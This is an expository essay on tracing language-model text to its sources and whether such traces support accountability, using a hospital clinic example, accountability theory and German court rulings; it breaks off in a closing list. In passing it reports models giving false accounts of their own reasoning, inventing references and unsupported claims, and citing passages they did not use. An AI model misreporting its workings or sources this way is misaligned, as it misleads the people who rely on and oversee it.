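# Tracing where language model text comes from: accountability and the limits of provenance tools

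## What it means to ask where a model's text came from

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. The provenance of that text is where it came from, including the documents behind a sentence, the program that wrote it, and the person who asked for it. A trace links a piece of generated text to its claimed source. Many researchers and regulators hold that people need traces to hold anyone accountable for what a model writes. Others think this expects too much of tracing. They disagree partly because "where did this come from?" can mean at least four things, and evidence that answers one of these questions may be useless for the others.

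### How a model writes, and what it keeps

To train a language model, developers first collect a very large body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and a training algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (billions of numbers) to make the correct token slightly more likely next time. This process repeats across trillions of tokens, and every training document changes the same set of weights.

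Writing comes later, with the weights fixed. A user supplies a prompt, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, the program picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle starts again. Pang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Sourcing*, a survey of the field, put everything the result depends on into one expression:

P(y | x, E, M, T, θ)

Here y is the output, x the user's input, E any outside material added to the prompt, M the model, T its training data and θ the weights. The expression is a little misleading because it puts all of these on the same level. The user's input and the outside material are present while the model writes, but the training data affect the output only through the weights. A provider (the organisation that trains a model or offers it to others) could delete every training document without changing what the model goes on to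 produce. As Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Data Trail*, the weights do not link back to the training data by default.

A model's weights also have no room for a full record of its training text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can store by training small models on random strings of bits, which contain no general patterns to learn, so anything the model retains must be memorised. They estimate that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. One of their examples is a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text, about 7 terabytes. At that rate, the model could hold some 3.6 gigabytes, or roughly one part in two thousand. The comparison is rough because text can be compressed, but nobody can compress ordinary prose two-thousandfold. When Morris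 and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised until they reached this capacity, and then general patterns increasingly replaced details about particular samples. Some passages are still stored word for word, but a model may reproduce one without having stored anything about the page it came from.

Developers can build models that are better at identifying where their text came from. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) continued training two small models on documents with their titles attached, and added synthetic questions and answers that tied each fact to its title in varied wording. The added material raised the share of the models' citations that were correct by up to 30.2 percentage points over attaching titles alone. *DebugLM* (2026) describes a similar idea, in which a model learns tags for the origin of its data during training. Guide Labs designed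 the model in *Steerling-8B* (2026) for tracing from the start, though the training trace it displays identifies whole collections, such as Wikipedia or ArXiv, rather than single documents. Models therefore usually lack a record of their sources because of how developers train them. But a title that a model has learned to attach to a fact is still a prediction and can be wrong.

Asking a model where its text came from is a poor way to find out. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when the company's model Claude adds 36 and 59, its internal computation follows two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other determining its last digit. When researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, its answer described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The references that models supply are also unreliable. In *How LLMs Cite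 and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten commercial models for scholarly references. Most of the models were small, and none was required to search. The share of references that Naser could not match to real works ranged from 11.4% to 56.8%, depending on the model.

### Retrieval, and a clinic's annual report

Many systems work around the missing record by giving the model documents to use as it writes. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search step ranks the passages in a collection by how well they fit the user's question and copies the best few into the prompt, commonly with numbers and an instruction to cite them. The model then writes its answer from this prompt. A context document is any document that reaches the model this way or that the user supplies directly.

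Context documents are far easier to trace than training documents, since the system can log what it fetched. In *Data Citation for Large Language Models*, Silvello (2026) describes training data as "in practice, lost to citation" and treats retrieved data as the place to start, provided that the system keeps the link between each stretch of output and the item it came from. Many systems record only which passages entered the prompt. The "[2]" at the end of a sentence is usually a token that the model predicted along with the words before it, rather than a record of which passage the sentence came from.

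Suppose a hospital administrator asks such a system how a small clinic did last year. The search step fetches one document, the clinic's annual report, which contains the sentences "The clinic treated 40 patients in 2025" and "Six were readmitted." The model writes:

1. The clinic treated 40 patients in 2025.
2. 15% were readmitted.
3. Most readmissions were for infection.
4. Readmissions are usually counted within 30 days.

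The four sentences look alike. The first is a quotation, and the second is an inference from six out of forty. The cause given in the third doesn't appear in any document. The fourth is general knowledge that the model learned in training.

### Four questions under one word

A person who asks where this answer came from may want to know which context documents the model worked from. In the example, they can open the log and find the annual report, but they cannot tell from the log which of the four sentences depend on it.

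Or the person may be asking which training documents led the model to write about infection, or about 30 days. Outsiders often cannot begin to answer this question, because providers of the best-known models keep their training data secret.

Another question is which model wrote the text, or whether a model wrote it at all. Some providers add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words, so that a detector can recognise their model's output. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) instead looks in a text for faint signs of the order of a particular model's training data.

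The last of the four is the person who directed the model, chose the report, and sent the answer on. Pang and colleagues also divide their subject into four: the model, its internal structure, its training data, and external data. They leave this person out, which is reasonable in a survey of technical methods, but it means that someone could trace a text along every dimension in the survey and still not know whom to contact about it.

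A short statement in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) shows that these questions are separate. The researchers name Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model that generated their synthetic training documents, list the other places where they had a model's help, and take full responsibility for the final content. The statement identifies the model and the people responsible, but not the texts Claude had learned from, although the paper is about methods for finding this out.

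### Support, use, influence and resemblance

Even when the question is only about documents, a document can be related to a sentence in several ways, and tools that report "the source" differ in which relation they measure.

A source supports a sentence when a reader of the source would conclude that the sentence is true according to it. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) turned this into a test in which human judges decide whether they can affirm "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the sentence. The judge first fills in whatever the context supplies, so that "he was 25 years old" becomes a full statement about George Harrison's age when a particular album was released. Simple reasoning over the source also counts, such as working out his age from a birth date and a release date. By design, the test does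 not assess whether the source is right, so a sentence copied from a mistaken report is still fully supported.

A model uses a context document when the document helps cause the output, so that the output would have been different, or less likely, without it. The natural way to test this is to remove or alter the document and run the model again. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) did this with six small open models, replacing a fact in the retrieved passages with a false variant. For between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could test, depending on the model, the answer kept the original fact, which must therefore have come from the weights. Because the passages contained that fact before the swap, checking whether they supported the answer would have revealed no problem.

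Influence is the same kind of relation applied to training. It is the change in a model's output that would follow from removing a document from the training data. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) defines this formally by comparing a model with a hypothetical twin trained on the same data minus one source. The comparison can use loss, which measures how improbable the given answer is under each model, or it can use the text the models write. Suppose the original model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If the twin gives "at least 3,000 kilometers", the missing source mattered to the claim. An answer of 3,475,000 metres makes the same claim, so the source did not matter to it, even if the loss changed a good deal. Retraining a large model once for every document is impractical, so practical methods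 estimate the difference. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) still calls the identification of the most influential training data "a fundamental open problem".

Worledge and colleagues conclude that support does not depend on which model wrote the sentence. The same documents would support the same words if another model or a person had written them. Influence does depend on the particular model and its training history, so a document published after training ended cannot have influenced a sentence, even if it supports that sentence perfectly.

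Resemblance is overlap in wording or meaning between an output and a document. Of the four relations, it takes the least computation to measure, but by itself it shows neither support nor influence. To test this difference directly, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, had models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented people, places and things. They also made "anti-documents", which keep an article's topic, name, style and much of its wording but delete or change the facts that answer the test questions. A method that relies on resemblance should rank an anti-document highly, even though it would be useless to a reader looking for the basis of an answer.

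### What each clinic sentence needs

A word-for-word match with the annual report shows that the report supports the quotation. To show that the system used the report, an investigator must also change 40 to 50 in it, run the system again and check whether the answer changes to match. A search of the training data might also find the identical sentence in another clinic's report, but that would show only resemblance.

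No document contains the figure of 15%, so a text search for it finds nothing or, worse, finds pages about an unrelated 15%. The trace has to point to two sentences and a calculation, 6 ÷ 40 = 0.15. Rashkin and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a source lists the running times of three films (178, 179 and 201 minutes) and the sentence gives 558 minutes for the trilogy. Besides adding the times, the judge must know that these films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times refer to the same edition. The clinic figure depends on a similar assumption, that the six were among the forty patients of 2025. The report makes this likely but does not state it, and a good trace would let the reader see that.

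The infection sentence fails the support test because nobody could affirm it "according to" the annual report. The report probably passes the test for use, since without it the model would have had no clinic or readmissions to write about, and the sentence would have been far less likely. Training documents that link readmission with infection may well have influenced the sentence too. But neither the report nor those documents are evidence of why these six patients came back. An accurate trace would therefore show that no input supports the statement. An invented statement like this is often called a hallucination.

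Many texts on health statistics support the 30-day sentence, but influence on it is hard to attribute to any one of them. The convention presumably appears so often in the training data that removing any single document would leave the sentence unchanged. By the removal test, each document therefore has almost no influence, although together they are the reason the model writes the sentence. According to *Prototype Language Models* (2026), memorised text should point to a small set of sources, while general knowledge should spread over many. The administrator needs one reliable reference for the convention, and it hardly matters whether the model learned from it. Citing the annual report would be wrong, and would also suggest that the clinic counted its six readmissions this way, which the report does not specify.

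### What it means to be accountable

"Accountability" is at least as loose a word as "provenance". Mark Bovens complained in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and proposed a narrow definition, originally for the institutions of the European Union. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, which is a person or an organisation, and a forum, such as a court, parliament, auditor, superior or journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

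In practice, the actor usually informs the forum, the forum questions the actor, and then the forum judges. Scholars have disputed whether the possibility of sanctions belongs in the definition. Bovens includes it because otherwise being held to account would be no different from handing over information. He prefers the milder word "consequences", which also covers bad publicity and the work of an ombudsman who cannot impose a fine. On this view, transparency is necessary for accountability but not sufficient, since an actor can publish any amount of information without a particular forum ever examining it.

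Suppose the administrator pastes the four sentences into a paper for the hospital's board. The administrator is then the actor and the board is the forum. The administrator has to explain whether they read the annual report and why they put a claim about infection in the paper. Traces could be used at the first stage, as information. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen as saying that accountability involves "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility", and a trace might help with the first two. How much information the board needs depends on what it asks. It needs only the report and a few minutes to see that the infection claim has no basis in the report. If a regulator asked the provider why its model supplies causes that no document contains, that would be a separate accountability relationship, with different conduct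 to explain, and the training data might then be relevant.

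## The case that tracing text to its inputs supports accountability

If the hospital board acts on the administrator's paper and the claim about infection turns out to be false, several people can honestly say the fault lies elsewhere. The administrator relied on the system, the company that built the search step supplied the right report, and the provider warned its customers that models make mistakes. People who want generated text to carry traces often have situations like this in mind, and their argument draws on a literature about computers and blame that is much older than language models.

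### How computing obscures blame

In a 1996 essay, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum worried that computers would lead to more and more harms for which nobody steps forward, sometimes out of real puzzlement and sometimes to avoid blame. Following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, she held that people are to blame for a harm when they caused it through a faulty action, and that accountable people step forward to answer for such harms. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, restates the essay and extends it to machine learning.

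Nissenbaum named four barriers to accountability. "Many hands" is the difficulty of identifying who is at fault when many people contributed to a system. In the clinic example, they include the provider's engineers, the people who wrote the training documents, the builders of the search step, the employee who wrote the annual report, and the administrator. "Bugs" are errors that developers present as inevitable, so that people accept them as a "consequence of a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable". Cooper and colleagues think this excuse has become more plausible since 1996, because even a well-built statistical model is sometimes wrong. Calling an error a "hallucination" can excuse it in the same way. The third barrier is that people blame the computer itself, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The fourth is that software companies own their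 products but disclaim liability for them in the terms of service.

A trace could weaken most of these barriers. It could narrow down whose contribution mattered, help to separate a mistake in a document from a mistake by the model, and lead an investigator from the computer back to people. It would not affect the terms of service. Cooper and colleagues call tracing harms through a chain of developers "an addressable technical challenge, not an insurmountable epistemological barrier". However, they were thinking of harms such as bias in a model that one company trains and another reuses, and finding the document behind a sentence is a much finer-grained task.

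The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, also in 1996, shows that a reconstruction can be worth having even if it doesn't identify a culprit. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, describes how a routine in the rocket's backup software crashed 37 seconds after launch while trying to fit a number into a format too small to hold it. The active copy was running the same computation and crashed almost immediately afterwards. The guidance software then received bad data and steered the rocket so sharply that it broke up, at a direct cost of about $370 million. The routine was not needed after lift-off. Investigators traced the failure to a design decision whose consequences nobody had fully analysed, and they spread responsibility across programmers, designers, test engineers and managers. No individual had to answer for it directly. Kroll doesn't consider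 this a failure of accountability, because the European Space Agency was clearly responsible and the blame laid on the whole development organisation changed how engineers worked.

### The argument in four premises

For generated text, the argument runs as follows:

1. Whoever answers for a text must be able to explain it.
2. Explaining a text requires knowing its inputs.
3. A trace supplies those inputs.
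4. Someone with the standing to question and judge can act on the trace.

The conclusion is that tracing text to its inputs supports accountability. Different writers have supplied different parts of this argument.

The person accountable for a generated text usually didn't compose its sentences. The journal Nature's policy, as quoted in UC Merced's *Nature Statement on Authorship and AI*, is that a language model cannot be an author because authorship "carries with it accountability for the work". *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models* (Radu and Rocher, 2026) holds that researchers who use generated text remain responsible for every claim in it. People who write their own sentences can usually give some account of where they got them. The administrator can't do this for the infection claim, and asking the model is no substitute, since models' accounts of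 their own workings are often false. Organisations already have this problem. One interviewee in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described colleagues copying generated content into their work without recording its origin, and called the lack of traceability a "significant issue".

Kroll explains why the answer has to come from records. Engineers can control a system by setting a rule in advance and checking that the system obeys it, or by keeping records that someone can examine afterwards. Setting a rule works well for a bridge that must bear a certain weight, but badly when the rule is contested or needs interpretation, and people often want to use AI in such areas. Nobody could list every acceptable sentence about a clinic in advance, so someone has to check the sentences after the model has written them. For Kroll, accountability also requires an "explicit and communicable"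 link between the actor and the outcome.

In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), Kroll turns this into a general principle, drawing on AI principles and policy documents from around the world. Traceability requires establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose. In *Decision Provenance* (2018), Singh, Cobbe and Norval focus on the data that flow between systems, often from one organisation to another. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), a study of the social network's recommendation software, cites their work for the view that accountability requires exposing these flows as well as inspecting the model.

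Kroll's records cover the design and purpose of a whole system, so a provider could keep excellent records and still be unable to say where the infection claim came from. The rest of this literature isn't mainly about sentences either. Researchers who study language models extend the argument to the documents behind a text. Worledge and colleagues quote an earlier paper by Bommasani and others: "Source tracing is vital for attributing ethical and legal responsibility for experienced harm". Bommasani and others add in the same sentence that this will require new technical research. Pang and colleagues present sourcing as a way to establish "verifiable accountability", and expect links from outputs to data to help with credit, fair compensation and diagnosing errors.

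Hohensinner and colleagues suggest that developers could trace false or harmful content back to flawed data, and could tell whether a bias came from the data or from how they built and trained the model. They could then label the faulty data before the next round of training. Worledge and colleagues point out that a tool that only finds documents supporting or contradicting an answer is of limited use here, because it cannot explain why the model gave that answer. A provider that could explain this would be able to tell a regulator what caused a failure. Providers mostly can't do this yet, because a model's weights do not normally link back to its training data.

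Finally, someone has to act on the trace. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives accountability much the same elements as Bovens's definition, and adds records that make actions and justifications traceable. An older proposal about privacy shows how tracing and enforcement can work together. As *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) summarises it, Weitzner and colleagues suggested that engineers should do more than try to prevent data leaks. They should also make leaks easy to trace, so that courts can identify the people responsible and punish them under existing law.

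The court still has to decide whether that person did anything wrong. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) makes this point about software development, where one technical definition of traceability is the degree to which each element "establishes its reason for existing". Records can link a piece of code to a manager's request, but they can't show whether the request was a good reason. Similarly, a trace might show that the administrator had the annual report open and left the infection claim in, but the board would have to judge whether that was careless.

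### Which premises are norms and which are facts

The premise that anyone accountable for a text must be able to explain it is normative. It sets a standard for people who publish or rely on text, so no experiment on a language model could refute it.

The argument is most vulnerable in its factual premise that a trace supplies the inputs. A tool may measure whether a source resembles or supports the text when the question is whether the model used the source or was influenced by it. An invented statement may also have no source. Researchers therefore have to test this premise separately for each kind of tool.

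The other two premises mix norms and facts. How much of a text's history an explanation needs depends on the question, and someone has to decide which questions are reasonable. Once a forum has chosen its question, which inputs bear on the answer is a factual matter. Whether anyone with standing receives a trace, understands it and acts on it is a fact about institutions, but who should have standing is a normative question. Cooper and colleagues propose that people who have suffered harm, or their representatives, deserve a place in the forum.

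If the premises are all true, they show that traces help to hold people accountable, which is a weaker conclusion than many of their defenders want. Bommasani and colleagues' word "vital" implies that accountability would fail without traces, which follows only if no other evidence would do. When tracing is impossible, the weaker conclusion implies only that a forum has lost one useful kind of evidence, while the stronger one implies that nobody can properly answer for the text, and perhaps that nobody should publish it.

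### Honesty and credit

Another argument for tracing is that whoever presents a text should say if it quotes, condenses or draws inferences from other people's work. Otherwise, readers may think the text is more original than it is, and the people who did the earlier work get no credit. This argument applies even when the text has harmed no one and no forum is asking questions.

Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025) develop this argument in *The Provenance Problem* with an imaginary case. A scholar gives a model some fragments of an argument and puts the polished paragraph it returns in an essay. The paragraph closely follows the ideas in an obscure paper, Smith (1975), which was in the model's training data. The scholar has never heard of Smith and so doesn't cite her. Earp and colleagues don't regard this as plagiarism in the conventional sense, because the scholar didn't intend to deceive anyone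 and, not knowing the paper existed, had no opportunity to credit it. But they think Smith may still have been wronged.

Their reason is that uncredited borrowing involves two wrongs, because one person receives credit they haven't earned and another loses credit they have earned. Disclosing the use of AI can correct the first, especially if the scholar publishes the prompts and the unedited output. Smith would still go uncredited, because only a link to her paper would tell readers her name.

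Readers who don't know where an idea came from can also miss later corrections to it. Earp and colleagues imagine that García (1978) found a subtle error in Smith's paper, and that Müller (1981) refined the argument to avoid it. A scholar who doesn't know that the idea is Smith's has no reason to look for García's or Müller's paper and may repeat the error. In a letter in Nature Machine Intelligence, Radu and Rocher likewise value citations partly because they place claims within existing research and let others scrutinise them. They add that misattribution does the most damage to researchers who already receive too little credit.

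People passed on ideas without credit long before language models. A senior colleague might have read Smith decades ago, forgotten the source, and suggested the idea over lunch. The colleague could then be partly to blame. A model cannot take any blame, so Earp and colleagues conclude that no one bears that share of it. They call this a "responsibility gap", a term from earlier work on machines that learn, and expect such gaps to become far more common as more scholars write with AI.

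How badly Smith has been treated depends on whether her paper made any difference to the model's output. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that one obscure article has only a weak causal link to any particular output, and that the model might have produced the same idea without her paper. The link is probably stronger for a paper that is well known in its field, and strongest for a text like the Bible, which appears in the training data many times. This is a problem for the credit argument, because the influence of the authors who most need a citation is the hardest to establish.

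*Academia Tracks Priority, Not Provenance* (2025), a post by the blogger 4gravitons, replies to a letter in Nature Machine Intelligence that made much the same case as Earp and colleagues. It argues that scholars mostly cite whoever published an idea first, whether or not they learned it from that person. Physicists speak of Yang–Mills theory because Yang and Mills published it, although Wolfgang Pauli seems to have had the idea earlier and Yang may have known about it. The people whose conversation shaped a paper are thanked in the acknowledgements, which nobody counts when hiring. Academia therefore never had a working system for recording where ideas come from that language models could have broken.

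This is a good objection to the idea that scholars only need to return to their old habits, but it makes Smith's claim easier to defend. If she published the idea first, by convention the scholar should cite her even if the model learned nothing from her paper. The scholar can find her paper through a careful literature search, one of the precautions that Earp and colleagues recommend, and a tool that detects resemblance might be enough. Estimates of influence become necessary when the aim is to reward actual contributions, as in proposals to pay authors whose work is used as training data.

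The law supports only part of this argument. Mezzi, Mertzani and colleagues (2025) explain in *Who Owns the Output?* that Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, an international copyright treaty, gives authors the right to claim authorship of their work even after they have sold the economic rights. The article leaves most of the details to national law, and the United States has no full statutory right of this kind. Copyright also generally protects an author's expression rather than the underlying ideas, so if the model put Smith's ideas into new words, her claim to credit is probably an ethical one. Whether the model drew on Smith is a factual question, separate from whether she should get credit. On the ethical question, Earp and colleagues themselves wonder whether scholarship should care less about individual credit and more about the knowledge that people produce together.

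### What a trace would give four people

Suppose the system gives the administrator an accurate trace for each of the four sentences about the clinic, and the traces stay attached to the paper.

A board member reading the paper could see at a glance that the infection claim has no source and the 30-day convention has no reference, and would know what to ask about without opening the annual report. They still wouldn't know whether the clinic had counted its patients correctly.

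The person who edits the board's papers could use the same information before anyone relied on the text. They could delete the infection claim or ask the clinic for its readmission records, and find a proper reference for the 30-day convention. They could also mark the 15% as the hospital's calculation, so that the board didn't mistake it for a figure the clinic had published. To do this, the editor needs to know which source each sentence came from and how the sentence relates to it. The editor could also see from the search log that the system fetched only one document, and might ask whether there were others.

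Credit for the number 40 probably matters very little to the annual report's author. It matters more that nobody attributes the infection claim to them. If a board member complained about infections at the clinic, the author could use the trace to show that the claim did not come from the report. Traces would also help with corrections. If the clinic later discovered that it had treated 60 patients, anyone with access to the traces could find the papers that used the old figure. A record of the calculation would show that the 15% had to change to 10%, a correction that a search for the number 40 might miss.

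The injured patient is the hardest case. Suppose the board believes infection is the main cause of readmission and ends follow-up calls to discharged patients to pay for new infection controls. One patient then takes the wrong dose of a drug and suffers lasting harm. The patient never saw the paper and may not know that a model wrote part of it. A trace would show that the claim about infection had no basis in the report. The record would have to include people as well as documents to identify who let the claim through, as in the network of people, models and texts that *Large Language Models Threaten Language's Epistemic and Communicative Foundations* (2025) proposes.

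Such a record would give the patient good evidence that someone at the hospital was at fault. On Feinberg's account of blame, the patient would also need to show that the fault caused the injury. The board might have ended the calls anyway to save money, and a call might not have caught the wrong dose. The minutes of the meeting and the patient's medical records would be better evidence of this than any trace of the text. The trace would probably be in the hospital's or the software company's logs, and the patient might need a court order to get it.

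## The case against resting accountability on tracing

The board's minutes would help the injured patient more than a trace of the text would. Critics of tracing think this is usually true, and that people who make accountability depend on traces are looking for it in the wrong place. Their objections come from fields as different as media studies, computer security and defamation law, and some are harder to answer than others.

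### Seeing a system and holding it to account

In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford (2018) write that most calls for transparency assume that observing a system produces insight, which becomes the knowledge people need to govern it. They list ten ways this can go wrong. Sometimes nobody can use the information, or the people it exposes are powerful enough not to care. An organisation that must open its records can hide a damaging page by printing everything, in hundreds of reams of paper. People can also see a system without understanding it. When Google's photo app labelled Black people "gorillas", engineers with full access to the software could not say precisely where the problem arose. Ananny and Crawford would rather examine the people, companies and rules around the software than look inside it.

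*Transparent to whom* similarly concludes that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. According to *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025), too much information can make users worse at spotting errors. A provider could attach a list of 500 training documents, ranked by estimated influence, to every sentence, and the hospital board would not know how to use it.

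Defenders of tracing can accept nearly all of this. Their argument already assumes that someone with standing acts on the trace, and Ananny and Crawford allow that holding a system to account may require access to its code, denying only that access is enough. Some of their criticism also doesn't apply to a trace to a context document, because such a trace is short, a layperson can read it, and it leads to a report that a person wrote rather than into the software. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), which treats traceability as central to accountability, calls for logs to record human interventions as well as input data and software versions, which is fairly close to looking across the system. The remaining worry is that publishing traces will substitute for accountability, since a provider that publishes them may seem to have answered to someone even if nobody has questioned it.

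### Origin and truth

*AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), a survey about worthless machine-written reports of security flaws, argues that what matters is "not provenance but correctness". A human analyst under time pressure can write an equally worthless report, and an analysis that has passed formal verification is useful whoever or whatever produced it. The survey uses "provenance" to mean whether a human or a machine wrote the text, but the argument applies equally to tracing a sentence to a source document. "The clinic treated 40 patients in 2025" is false if the clinic miscounted, even though the source fully supports it, while the 30-day sentence is true despite having no source in the prompt. On this view, people would do better to check whether a sentence is right than to spend hours finding out where it came from.

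Whether this is good advice depends on whether anyone can check the claim without its source. A security engineer can often run the program to see whether the flaw exists, but the administrator cannot recount the clinic's patients, so finding the source is most of the checking they can do. *The Verification Crisis* (2026), a survey of experts on AI-generated disinformation, goes further and recommends that toolmakers verify provenance instead of trying to determine truth. Its respondents did not want an AI "arbiter of truth". But knowing that a figure came from the clinic helps only because readers have some reason to trust a clinic about its own patient numbers, and that reason is not part of the trace.

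Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond "Made with AI"* that a "Made with AI" label does not show what supports a claim. In an experiment with 81 participants, they tested a display of the density of verified claims in a text. Participants who saw the display separated truth from fabrication by 4.15 points, a very large effect, while those who saw no signal did not detectably separate them. However, the display was idealised and showed claims as already verified. The result is good evidence that readers benefit from seeing the outcome of a check, but much weaker evidence that they would benefit from learning only a text's origin.

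### Answering for text without tracing it

This objection has the most legal support. In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to searches for a Munich publishing house. People who ran that search got a generated summary that began with "Yes". According to the summary, the publisher lured customers into subscription traps and had links to other dubious companies. In May, a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making most of these statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

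The court applied a rule that whoever causes such an interference must stop it, whether or not they were at fault. It treated the summary as Google's own statement because Google had introduced the AI, offered it to users and alone could influence its algorithms. Google objected that readers could see the links and knew they had to check them. The court answered that people remain liable for a statement even if further research would expose it as false, and compared the summary to a front-page headline that readers understand without opening the newspaper. It also noted that the publisher could not have sued the linked websites, since they had not made the statements. When a statement is invented, there may be nobody else to sue. The judgment does not discuss what the model had learned in training.

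Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, argues from the case that a company's board can be accountable for an output without understanding it, but it needs control over the system that produces such outputs. By the same reasoning, the hospital is accountable for the infection sentence because it put the sentence in a paper, and it is up to the hospital to work out where the sentence came from.

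The law is unsettled. Google said it would appeal the Munich judgment (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). Four days after that judgment, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results, reasoning that users understand the summaries as drawn from other people's websites (law firm Grunecker, *AI Search Engines Before German Courts*, 2026). In the United States, Google failed in July to end a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false AI statements, but that ruling only lets the case continue (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) oppose blanket immunity for AI speech but see many obstacles to holding anyone liable for it. Proof may be one such obstacle.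 *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) would make a model's creator liable when a defective design caused the defamatory publication, which a claimant can hardly show without some evidence of how the system works.

The Munich case also relied partly on tracing. The court gave particular weight to a comparison between the summary and the pages it linked to. None of those pages connected the publisher with the other companies, and the first one listed, a law firm's warning about another business, did not mention the publisher at all. This helped persuade the court that Google was making statements of its own. The court added that Google could have made the same comparison but had not done so even after the publisher complained. The evidence that the summary was false came from elsewhere, mainly a sworn statement that the publisher had no ties to the other companies.

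Some complaints must start by linking an output to a document. In a copyright case about memorised text, LG München I (2025) held the operators of a language model liable for infringing outputs because they, rather than users who typed simple prompts, controlled those outputs. An author who brings such a claim still has to show which work the output reproduces.

Liability without fault also gives only part of what Bovens means by accountability. It settles who must face the consequences, but that actor may still be unable to explain what happened. A hospital that has to pay for a mistake has a good reason to find out how it happened, and will probably want traces to do so.

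### Many documents, each with a little influence

When a model writes from what it learned in training, a short list of sources may be wrong in principle. Suppose that 10,000 training documents contributed equally to the 30-day sentence. A tool that names five of them accounts for 0.05% of the total, and tiny errors in its estimates decide which five. Readers will naturally think that the model got the convention from those five documents, which then get credit or blame that the other 9,995 deserve just as much. A more accurate tool would not help, because any short list would still leave out nearly all the documents that contributed.

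The objection is sound, but it applies only to tracing influence, and mainly when the output states common knowledge. Experiments have to determine how thinly influence spreads in real models. Where it does spread thinly, a tool can truthfully report that thousands of documents contributed and none mattered much, which is quite useful to know. The objection is strongest against proposals to pay authors for their contribution to an output, because these need a share for each author even when the shares are too small to measure.

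### What disclosure costs

A small clinic's six readmitted patients may be easy to identify. If tracing the sentence about infections led to their medical records, every reader of the board's paper could learn why each patient came back. Training data also contain personal information, and a tool that displays a matching passage republishes any personal information in it.

Ananny and Crawford note that companies defend secrecy as a way to protect their investments and to stop people from gaming their systems. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the resulting conflict between providers, who want to meet their disclosure duties without harming their private interests, and the people a system affects, who want enough disclosure to exercise their rights. Tracing may also falsely reassure readers, because a page full of source numbers can look as though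 someone has checked it. Researchers can measure this risk in experiments.

Most of these drawbacks come from publishing a trace rather than making one. A court or an auditor can examine a trace that the public never sees. Ananny and Crawford themselves reject the choice between complete secrecy and total openness. They contrast WikiLeaks, which released a whole database of Afghan war logs, with Edward Snowden, who let trusted journalists decide what to reveal. Confidential inspection also has a drawback, since everyone else must trust the inspectors.

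Keeping traces confidential cannot solve the problem of false reassurance, because readers have to see a trace to use it. Marking unsupported sentences as prominently as supported ones might help, if the tool can distinguish them.

### A trace as a lead

Many of these objections are much weaker if investigators treat a trace as a lead rather than a conclusion. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) takes roughly this view of cryptographically signed records for media. It describes them as "infrastructure" that makes auditing easier but does not guarantee that fakes will disappear. Such records can raise confidence in the items that carry them without labelling everything else, so institutions should start where authenticity matters most, such as election information and court evidence.

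*Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of detecting AI-written text, reaches the compatible conclusion that resemblance in style cannot establish a document's full history and that a valid signature does not prove the recorded history is true or complete. The paper recommends keeping drafts, notes and records of sources during the work, and asking writers to explain their work aloud. People can fake some of this evidence, but it contains information that the finished text does not.

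In the Munich case, the link to the law firm's article was a terrible citation but a useful lead. Anyone who opened it could see that the article was about a different business, and could guess that the system had attached one company's alleged misdeeds to another. The court concluded that one claim, about invoices after telephone calls that never took place, recognisably rested on this article. No one had removed the article and run the system again, which would have been the proper test of whether the system had used it, but the court's conclusion is very likely right and was enough to explain the mistake.

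How reliable a lead must be depends on how it will be used. An editor can open five documents to find the one that matters, but nobody should accuse five authors on the same evidence. The middle position, which treats traces as leads, also requires defenders of tracing to give up the claim that traces are "vital" to accountability.

### The disputed questions

People who agree that a trace is a lead can still disagree about how much tracing is worth. Most of this disagreement is about four largely factual questions.

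1. **Do traces show support, use or influence?** The Munich court could manage with support. An engineer who wants to repair the system needs to know about use, and an author who wants payment for training data needs to know about influence.

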